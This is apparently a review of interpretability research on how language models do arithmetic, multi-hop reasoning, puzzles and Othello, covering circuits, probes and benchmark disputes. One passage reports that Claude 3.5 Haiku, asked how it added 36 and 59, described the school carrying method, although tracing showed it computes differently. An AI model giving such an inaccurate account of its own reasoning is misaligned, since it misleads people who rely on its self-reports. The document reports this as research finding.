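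They then took calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. For multiplication, copying corrected 80 to 85 per cent. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

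Naganna and colleagues infer that the forms use the same circuit in different states of activity. However, the copied activity comes from late layers of a run in which the model has already worked out the right answer to the same sum. The transfer therefore shows that the model can turn that activity into the right output in the failed run, but not why it failed to produce the activity itself. The cause could be an earlier step, such as picking out the operands in a word problem.

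The roles of the shared neurons were less stable across forms than their importance. Only 54 per cent of the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same set of types in all three forms, and the average over the four operations was 30.6 per cent. Both figures are far above chance, which was about 5 per cent for addition and lower for the other operations. Either many neurons respond to somewhat different patterns in different forms, or the 60 per cent criterion gives unstable labels. Reuse across forms is evidence against the model memorising particular strings of text, but it doesn't distinguish a bag of heuristics from a general algorithm, since either could be reused.

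### When number and unit disagree

Comparing quantities gives a clearer test, because simple cues can point to the wrong answer. Sasaki and colleagues asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as which of two lengths or masses is larger. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. Errors clustered where one quantity had the larger number, the other had the larger unit, and the two differences nearly cancelled.

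An exact conversion with some internal noise would also fail on close comparisons. To separate the explanations, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple linear models that predict how strongly a language model prefers one answer. They trained these on 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B, the fitted models explained the following shares of the variance in the preference:

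| Information given to the fitted model | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference between the quantities, on a logarithmic scale | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Exact differences in numeral and in unit | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

In close comparisons, where one quantity is at most about 1.6 times the other, the preference hardly depended on which quantity was larger but depended heavily on the two crude cues. Those cues are the same for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, although the right answer changes. Noise in an exact conversion would not explain why the crude cues predict the preference so well.

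Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to find the directions in the running state that hold the numeral difference and the unit difference, then replaced both differences with values from other questions. In Qwen3-4B, the output changed as predicted in about 88 to 96 per cent of cases at the layers for which they report repeated runs, against 50 per cent by chance. It changed as predicted less often when they used directions meant to hold each quantity's converted size.

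The experiment shows that the model compares numerals and units separately before combining them, but it can't show that the comparison is crude. Sasaki and colleagues predicted the new answer using the correct rule, which adds the exact numeral difference to the exact unit difference. The evidence for coarse heuristics therefore comes mainly from the fitted models. When Sasaki and colleagues let a version of Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning, it often converted the units explicitly. Asked to compare 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose correctly.

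### Which multiplication method do models prefer?

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, use "heuristic" to mean a whole written method, not a single neuron's rule. Their examples are column multiplication, decomposition (47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36), and rounding and correcting (49 × 51 = 50² − 1). These methods always give the right answer if carried out correctly, so they are algorithms in the sense used here.

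Researchers gave models the same multiplications as text, images and, where possible, audio. The models read the numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy in every format, but most of them failed at the calculation as the numbers grew longer and had fewer zeros. A procedure with a small chance of error at each step would also fail more often on such numbers, so the failures don't by themselves point to a bag of heuristics.

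One experiment tested which methods are favoured by two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images. It followed each problem with a short opening for each method in turn, such as "split one factor into place-value parts", and measured the model's loss on those words. A lower loss means the model assigns the opening a higher probability. The table shows each method's loss minus that of a neutral opening, averaged over 144 problems.

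| Model and input | Decomposition | Rounding | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, text | −0.51 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| 30B, image | 0.92 | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| 235B, text | 1.47 | 1.88 | 2.34 |
| 235B, image | 1.46 | 2.21 | 2.27 |

Decomposition ranked first among the methods in all four rows, though sometimes by a small margin. In three rows, the neutral opening was more probable than any of the methods' openings. The preferred method matched the one a problem was designed to suit in only 28.5 to 34 per cent of cases. The problems were split roughly equally among the three methods, so a model that always preferred the same one would do about as well. Balter and colleagues caution that the test measures how probable an opening is under the model and doesn't directly reveal the algorithm the model uses.

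Balter and colleagues also trained each model on about 1,000 worked examples of a single method. Across the three methods, the smaller model's answers switched between right and wrong in 114 of 432 cases, and 113 of those switches were from right to wrong. For the larger model, 117 of 121 switches were from right to wrong. Balter and colleagues suggest that the original models have an internal selector, and that letting it choose among methods works better than imposing any one method. But a control version, trained only to imitate the format of worked solutions, also got worse far more often than it improved, so the damage may come from the training format rather than from losing the choice between methods.

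## Do language models also share one general addition procedure?

The year after Nikankin and colleagues published the bag-of-heuristics account, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama-3.1-8B, and argued that all three add with a version of the Clock, the procedure that small networks learn for modular addition.

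Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent. The two older models did far worse in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, where operands went up to 300. The smaller numbers probably explain part of the gap. The prompt probably explains some of it too, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that adding an instruction such as "Output ONLY a number" improved accuracy considerably.

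### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined the running state after the first layer. A Fourier transform of these states showed strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the states also moved roughly linearly with the number along the direction in which they varied most.

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which 17 sits directly below 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined one line with four circles, of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which gives each number a nine coordinates:

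B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The model of the running state is then helix(a) = C·B(a), where C is the matrix, fitted by regression, that best maps these coordinates to the state. For example, 27 is at 27 on the line, 7/10 of the way round the period-10 circle, 2/5 of the way round the period-5 circle, 27/100 of the way round the period-100 circle, and at the point for odd numbers on the period-2 circle. The choice of periods involved some judgement. The period-2 wave disappeared from the Fourier transform when the researchers analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, and they chose 100 partly because people count in base 10.

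To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on a sum such as 11 + 38, replaced the state at "11" with the fitted helix point for 27, and measured how much the logit of 65, the correct answer to 27 + 38, rose. For comparison, they also tried the real state for 27 and a version based on principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the nine directions along which the states vary most, regardless of what they mean. The table gives GPT-J's average logit rise at the best layer.

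| Task | Real state | PCA, nine directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 for x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 per cent of the effect of the real state. Deleting the helix directions damages addition about as much as deleting the whole state, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no effect. But the helix does worse than PCA in the bottom three rows. The last task only requires the model to repeat a, so the helix seems to miss something about the number itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number representations may have further structure that tasks other than addition use.

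### The Clock in GPT-J

They then traced how GPT-J gets from two helices to an answer:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token.
3. Neuron layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. Neuron layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logits of matching answers.

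At some layers, a nine-coordinate helix for the sum restored the right answer better than the top 27 PCA directions did. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to answer 80 per cent of the prompts correctly. The inputs to these neurons were close to sums of waves in a, b and a + b, and replacing the inputs with fitted waves kept about 75 per cent of the performance.

The evidence is weakest for step 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the trigonometric identities of the Clock, but they could not isolate that computation. A Pizza-like procedure would also end with a helix for the sum, so the evidence for circles is stronger than the evidence for the Clock in particular. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that model probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because each of its neurons multiplies two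 readings of the running state, unlike GPT-J's neurons. More generally, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models can arrive at similar representations of numbers and still differ fundamentally in functional structure. It also reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the way the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether Fourier features appear at all.

Circles may be useful because a line alone is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. But for answers below 100, adding numbers along this line got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums right, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent.

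The circles also help explain GPT-J's mistakes. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was ten too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and ten too high in 27.9 per cent. Suppose each circle contributes a cosine that peaks at the right answer, as in the Clock, with equal weights. For 27 + 38, the right answer, 65, then scores 4, while 64 and 66 score 1.12 and 55 and 75 score 3.81. The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 cannot separate numbers ten apart, so only the period-100 circle and the line can. A forgotten carry would also give an answer ten too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common when the last digits required a carry. They trace the errors to the final step, where the neurons that write the answer boost numbers ten apart together.

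### From 6 + 8 to February

If Llama-3.1-8B has a general addition procedure, it should also use it for questions that don't look like sums. Feucht and colleagues tested this with months, weekdays and hours. To answer "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8, even though it represents months on a circle of 12 and could move six places round it.

They located the calculation by swapping parts of the running state at the last token. Just before the neurons of layer 18 act, a swap can change the starting month or the number of months separately, and 93 to 99 per cent of swaps work as predicted across the three calendar tasks. Just after those neurons act, swaps of the starting month mostly fail, and the result becomes available instead. A circle of months becomes readable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it to add.

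They then swapped results between ordinary sums and calendar questions. The result of "6 + 8 =", copied into any month question, should make the model answer February. These swaps worked at least 40 per cent of the time for all three calendars, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap. In the other direction, the result of "six months after August", copied into an ordinary sum, should produce 14. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and the swap never made a month more likely. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their results produced different numbers when copied, so the model still holds the full sum at this stage, such as 15 rather than 3.

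The circles would predict the "plus 100" answers. 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so the model needs something else, such as a line, to tell them apart. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are always small.

The 28 neurons that carry out the addition are about 0.2 per cent of layer 18's neurons. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the layer's other neurons left it at 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle of its own period. In the question about four hours after 18:00, for example, the vectors from the period-5 group add up to an arrow that points to the place for 22, which is remainder 2 on division by 5. The period-2 group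 has only two neurons, which separate odd from even sums. Switching off those two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

Feucht and colleagues also trained Fourier probes on ordinary sums and used them to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. This worked on average, but they had to amplify the signal tenfold, and steering barely changed some answers. The results for weekdays were even messier. Swaps from weekday questions into ordinary sums gave numbers four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5, and they do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

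The model uses the same procedure across tasks, but the procedure does not work for modular arithmetic in general. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B directly for (a + b) modulo k, it did badly for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. It did better on calendar questions over the same range of sums. It answered every month question correctly when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55 per cent when the answer passed December. Even when the model answered incorrectly, the researchers could use swaps to recover the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. For twenty months after October, for example, that sum is 30. They did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model and questions that count forwards.

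### The order in which parts of a sum appear

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of a close relative, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found four stages. The form of the question, such as whether the two numbers are the same, became readable first. Carries and sums followed, with probe accuracy rising steeply in the middle layers and approaching 100 per cent by layer 19. Probes read the separate digits of the answer with high accuracy only after about layer 28. The full answer first became the model's top prediction somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

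The middle stage fits the calculation that Feucht and colleagues found at layer 18. The digits appear later than the sum, but this is weak evidence that the model computes the whole sum before splitting it into digits, the reverse of the school method. Each sum probe had to tell apart only ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, and the last digit alone is enough for that. The digit probes also had fewer examples. Yan cautions that his evidence, like any from probes alone, is only correlational.

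### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar division of labour in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where two paths work in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other finds its exact last digit. For 36 + 59, the rough path estimates a sum near 92, and the precise path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. If the estimate were 89, the nearest would be 85, so a bad estimate could produce the same off-by-ten errors that GPT-J makes.

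The precise path contains something like an entry for 6 + 9 in a memorised table of single-digit sums. Anthropic's researchers found that the model also uses this entry outside arithmetic, such as when it predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 (1959 + 36 = 1995). When they replaced the entry with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A stored answer can therefore be part of a general procedure, because all sums whose operands end in 6 and 9 can use it.

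When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence in this dispute. Anthropic also cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

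### Do the two camps describe the same neurons?

Language models probably do largely share one general addition procedure. One of the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues describe is a neuron that raises the logits of numbers ending in 5 when a sum ends in 5. But a rule that equals 1 for numbers ending in 5 and 0 otherwise is the same as a constant plus waves of periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. The helix includes three of those periods. Using only those three and the constant, the rule is less sharp but still works, giving 0.6 for numbers ending in 5 and at most about 0.22 for others. Ten such neurons, one for each last digit, could therefore be ten separate rules or one representation of the last digit on a circle.

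The way the neurons combine favours the circle explanation. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B write to shared circles, and those with the same period together give one position. A shared procedure also explains why Naganna and colleagues found many of the same important neurons whether a sum appeared in symbols, code or words, and why a single answer depends on many partial rules, which Nikankin and colleagues took as evidence of a bag of heuristics.

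Other findings are harder to fit into one base-10 procedure. Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction neuron for results divisible by 8, a period the helix lacks, and division neurons that respond to small sets of unrelated numbers. They also found that many neurons stay inactive on some prompts that fit their rule. Some of these gaps could come from neurons that multiply two readings. One period-5 neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5, so it would miss about four-fifths of the sums that leave remainder 1. But for ordinary sums, all 28 neurons respond to a mixture of both operands, so this may not explain the gaps in Nikankin and colleagues' results.

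The errors also have more than one source. GPT-J's answers that are off by ten seem to arise when it reads out the sum, and Llama-3.1-8B often fails when it converts a correct sum into a month. Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B failed, its rules gave the right answer slightly too little support. These could be faults in different parts of one procedure, or signs that the models have several procedures of uneven quality.

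The clearest gap in the helix account is how models add longer numbers. The helix tests cover numbers below 100, and in GPT-J the line breaks at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 95.3 per cent of six-digit sums right in Yan's tests. Its tokens hold at most three digits, so it must pass carries between them, and the helix account does not explain how. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, reads every digit as a separate token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that it must need additional algorithms even for two-digit sums.

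## Do language models reason by general procedure or by shallow cues?

A language model outputs one token per pass through its layers, so it has to compute an answer such as 65 in a single pass if it writes no intermediate steps. If it does write them, later passes can use the results of earlier ones. These two kinds of reasoning need separate evidence, because written steps can follow a general procedure even if heuristics produce each step. For example, a person can add by the school method using 100 memorised single-digit sums. Qwen3-4B may be another example, since Sasaki and colleagues found that it relied on crude cues when it made comparisons immediately but often converted the units when it wrote out its reasoning.

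### Two hops in one pass

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied single forward passes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned from similar sentences in its training data.

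To find out, the researchers trained 30 million units, called features, to stand in for the model's neurons. Unlike many single neurons, each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features activated which others on this prompt, and found two routes to the answer, used in parallel. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. The other was a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin.

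The substitute only approximates the model, so they tested the chain in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The second hop therefore works on whichever state it receives, which a stored link between Dallas and Austin could not do. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but needed a stronger intervention.

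Each hop still retrieves a memorised fact, so the general part is how the hops connect. It is unknown how often the model uses the chain. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes.

The researchers also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning adding up at the last word to pick one that fit both. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed to suit. In 25 other poems, they injected features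 for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

The candidate words seem to come from simple associations between sounds and words, but the chosen word then guides several later forward passes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

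### Composition and comparison in small transformers

Outsiders don't know exactly which facts a commercial model saw in training, or in what combinations. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training eight-layer transformers on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities. The composition task used two-hop questions, which resembled answering "when was Barack's wife born?" from the separate facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. In training, the network saw all the individual facts but only some of the two-hop questions, and the researchers excluded 5 per cent of the facts from those questions entirely.

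After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99 per cent of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on unseen questions about the facts that had not been set aside had never exceeded 9.2 per cent. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of those unseen questions correctly, another case of grokking. The improvement came sooner when the training data contained more two-hop questions per fact. On questions about the facts that had been set aside, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

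Wang and colleagues used activation patching at several points in training to find out why. Early on, the network mostly linked whole questions to their answers. Later, its lower layers found the intermediate entity (Michelle) and its upper layers looked up the fact about her. The upper layers need their own copy of that fact, and they learn one only if the fact appears as the second hop of some training question. For the facts set aside, the lower layers still found the right intermediate entity, but the upper layers had no copy of the fact to look up.

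The network did better at comparison. To decide which of two people is older, it retrieved both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers. It needed only one copy of each fact, and it also succeeded on facts it had never seen in a comparison.

A harder version omitted some values, so the models had to infer them from comparisons with other entities. The small network got 99.3 per cent right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts in their prompts, got at most 37.3 per cent, and guessing would give 33.3. Asking Gemini to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy from 28.7 to 11.3 per cent, mostly because it concluded that the question had no answer. The comparison favours the small network, which had trained on these facts at length, while Gemini had to search about 28,000 of them in its prompt.

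If composition is hard because each layer has its own store of facts, sharing one set of weights between layers should help. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested networks built this way, and the networks learned to answer two-hop questions about the facts set aside. The procedure was still not fully general. When the researchers taught a trained network 2,000 new facts, it could immediately use a new fact for the first hop, but it failed when it needed one for the second hop, even though it had found the right intermediate entity.

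### Predicting symbols from a hidden source

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, looked for an algorithm in ordinary language models on a task with a known best solution, predicting the next symbol from a hidden Markov model. Such a model is like a machine with internal states, for example four, that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on its state, and then moves at random to its next state. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every symbol.

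Dai and colleagues gave 12 open models sequences from 75 such machines, without further training. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer. The researchers compared these predictions with those of several known algorithms, and none matched the models in every setting. They ruled out the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates the machine's probabilities explicitly, because it does well on short sequences and the models do not. Three families of algorithm remained. Two learn from the sequence so far how to weight the last few symbols, or combinations of them. The third, the spectral family, estimates how the machine behaves from counts of neighbouring symbols and updates a belief about its state.

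Next, they looked inside Qwen3-1.7B. For each candidate algorithm, they probed the running state for the algorithm's intermediate values and then ran interchange interventions, using states from other sequences. The results depended on the machine:

- **Slow changes and noisy symbols.** The model has to combine evidence from many symbols. In layers 0 to 2, the probe read the correct belief accurately, but replacing even the whole state there did not steer the prediction. In later layers it did.
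- **Fast changes and clear symbols.** The latest symbol almost gives away the hidden state. Replacing the values of a simple rule that uses only that symbol steered the prediction nearly as well as replacing the true belief.

A probe could read the simple rule's values in both settings, but replacing them had essentially no effect when the symbols were noisy. Probing alone would therefore have pointed to a method that the model was not using. Replacing the state may have failed in the first three layers because it changes the state only at the last token, so later attention heads can still read the original sequence from the tokens before it. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, the probe also succeeded, but replacing the state failed throughout.

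Across both settings, the rule that weights the last few symbols steered Qwen3-1.7B best. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the best prediction from a limited window instead of carrying out full inference. Such a method has a short description and works on any sequence, but it isn't exact, so it is neither a clean algorithm nor a bag of unrelated rules. The study compared only the methods its authors had listed, so another method might fit better.

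### Maths problems with changed details

Some evidence that models rely on shallow cues when they write out their reasoning comes from changing problems in ways that should not matter. The 2023 paper *Faith and Fate* made an early version of the argument, and Wang and colleagues cite it for the view that transformers reduce multi-step reasoning to pattern matching. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that varies the names, numbers and clauses in 100 school maths problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports their most cited result, that adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

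*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models on GSM-Symbolic and found that altering the problems had a statistically significant effect on only eight. The altered problems tended to contain larger whole numbers, which partly or fully explained the decline in accuracy in several cases, since a model could set up a problem correctly and then get the arithmetic wrong. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

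Newer models cope much better with these changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of alteration to maths problems. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Open-weight models lost far more, but mainly when the alteration distorted the text or encoded it visually, and some, including Qwen3, fell to zero. All the models coped fairly well with changes of wording. When a model can't decipher the text of a problem, we can't tell from its failure whether it has a method for solving the problem.

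In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior*, which uses the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic, only GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed when the researchers inserted distracting material. However, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of harder, olympiad-style problems on which frontier models still lose accuracy after changes that leave the answer the same, such as renamed variables, irrelevant details and typing errors. These examples don't show how common such drops are.

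### Puzzles of increasing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two groups of checkers on a line swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is also there. In the fourth puzzle, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

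The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. In three of the puzzles, it collapsed at around these sizes:

| Puzzle | Size | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 or 8 disks | 127 or 255 moves |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 moves |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 moves |

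The models failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle but made about 100 correct moves in a longer Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. Near the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less, although they had room to write more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, although a model that could reliably carry out a written procedure should have benefited.

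A small, constant chance of error per move doesn't explain the results either. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error around move 100, which implies an error rate of roughly 1 per cent. At that rate, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about 73 per cent of the time, but its accuracy was nearly perfect. With 12 disks, it failed before move 50. The puzzle's size therefore affected how the model approached even the early moves.

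### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments measured the limits of the test. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can write out a full solution for at most about 12 disks. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the experiments counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures.

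The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* omits those puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The output limit explains less of the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks the first error came around move 40, far short of any limit. Other critics had blamed random errors, which become more likely over a long answer, but DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the researchers removed the randomness from its token choices. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came before the token limit and suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short. Some outputs do explicitly break off for this reason.

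Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, though he ran too few trials for a statistical test. The models could write the algorithm even though they could not carry it out move by move. But the program is a textbook example, so they could have reproduced it from memory.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. In most trials, the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, so they were not following a working procedure.

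River Crossing gave the opposite result. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it for 100 pairs with a boat for four. A very simple rule is enough for this case, since one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, which have far fewer valid solutions. A long answer is therefore not an obstacle in itself, although the same model failed to sustain another simple procedure for 255 steps.

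### What a score says about the mechanism

A high score can come from a procedure, from heuristics or from memorised answers. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 version of an American maths competition than on the 2024 version, although people did better on the newer one. One possible reason is that the 2024 problems had appeared in the models' training data. When a benchmark lets a model write out its reasoning, the score reflects both what the model can compute in one pass and what the written steps add. *Think Fast* (2026) tests frontier models without written reasoning, and their results are very uneven. GPT-5.5, for example, scores between 1 and 63 per cent on the language and strategy benchmarks. Models may have good shortcuts for only some of the tasks, but the tasks also differ in how many steps they need.

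A low score is just as ambiguous, because a system can follow a sound procedure and still give wrong answers. The small network that learned composition scored zero on the held-out facts, although it had a two-step procedure and carried out the first step correctly. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), models wrote a program for each maths problem and a computer ran it. This method was the least robust of those tested when names and numbers changed. The computer executes the program exactly, so the fault was probably in how the models translated the problems into code.

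He and colleagues trained two kinds of network that could not be told apart by test score. Long after fitting their training data, both learned to answer two-hop questions about the held-out facts. The intermediate entity could be read from the middle layers of one kind but not the other, which had trained on extra questions that used those facts only as the second hop. When the researchers taught both kinds new facts, the networks without a readable intermediate entity memorised the facts but could not combine them with old ones. This suggests that the researchers had not simply missed an entity stored in an unfamiliar form.

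## Do networks that play Othello and chess model the game or apply move rules?

A network that reads only a list of Othello or chess moves could work out the position on the board and then find the moves that the position allows. It could also predict likely next moves directly from recent ones, using regularities in the games it trained on. A network that works out the position has a world model, which is an internal representation of the state of the game that the network uses to produce its output. It might still compute that representation with many local rules, so researchers have had to answer both whether a network represents the board and how it computes that representation.

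### Othello-GPT and its board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello for *Emergent World Representations* because it has far too many possible games to memorise but simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs, in a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares on the far side of the board.

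Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, on 20 million games. Every move in those games was chosen at random from the legal ones, so the network learned to predict legal moves, not good ones. It received each game only as a list of moves, with no board or rules. Each move was a token such as "A4", and there was one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The network's top prediction was an illegal move in only 0.01 per cent of cases.

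The network does worse over whole games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, generated 1,000 games by sampling each move from the network's own probabilities, and 885 were legal from start to finish. A constant risk of about 0.2 per cent per move would give the same result, but the actual risk grew as the games went on.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the running state whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the running state, got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. Either the network stored the board in a complicated form, or the stronger probes were computing part of the board state themselves.

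Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores the board simply, but records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour. It needs this distinction because it predicts moves for both players. A direction in the running state that stands for "mine" refers to black discs before black's moves and to white discs before white's, so a linear probe for "black" fails. After they relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, linear probes read almost all of them correctly. The table shows the percentage of squares each probe got right, with the layers numbered from 0 to 7.

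| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained network | 35.1 | 34.8 | 34.4 |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

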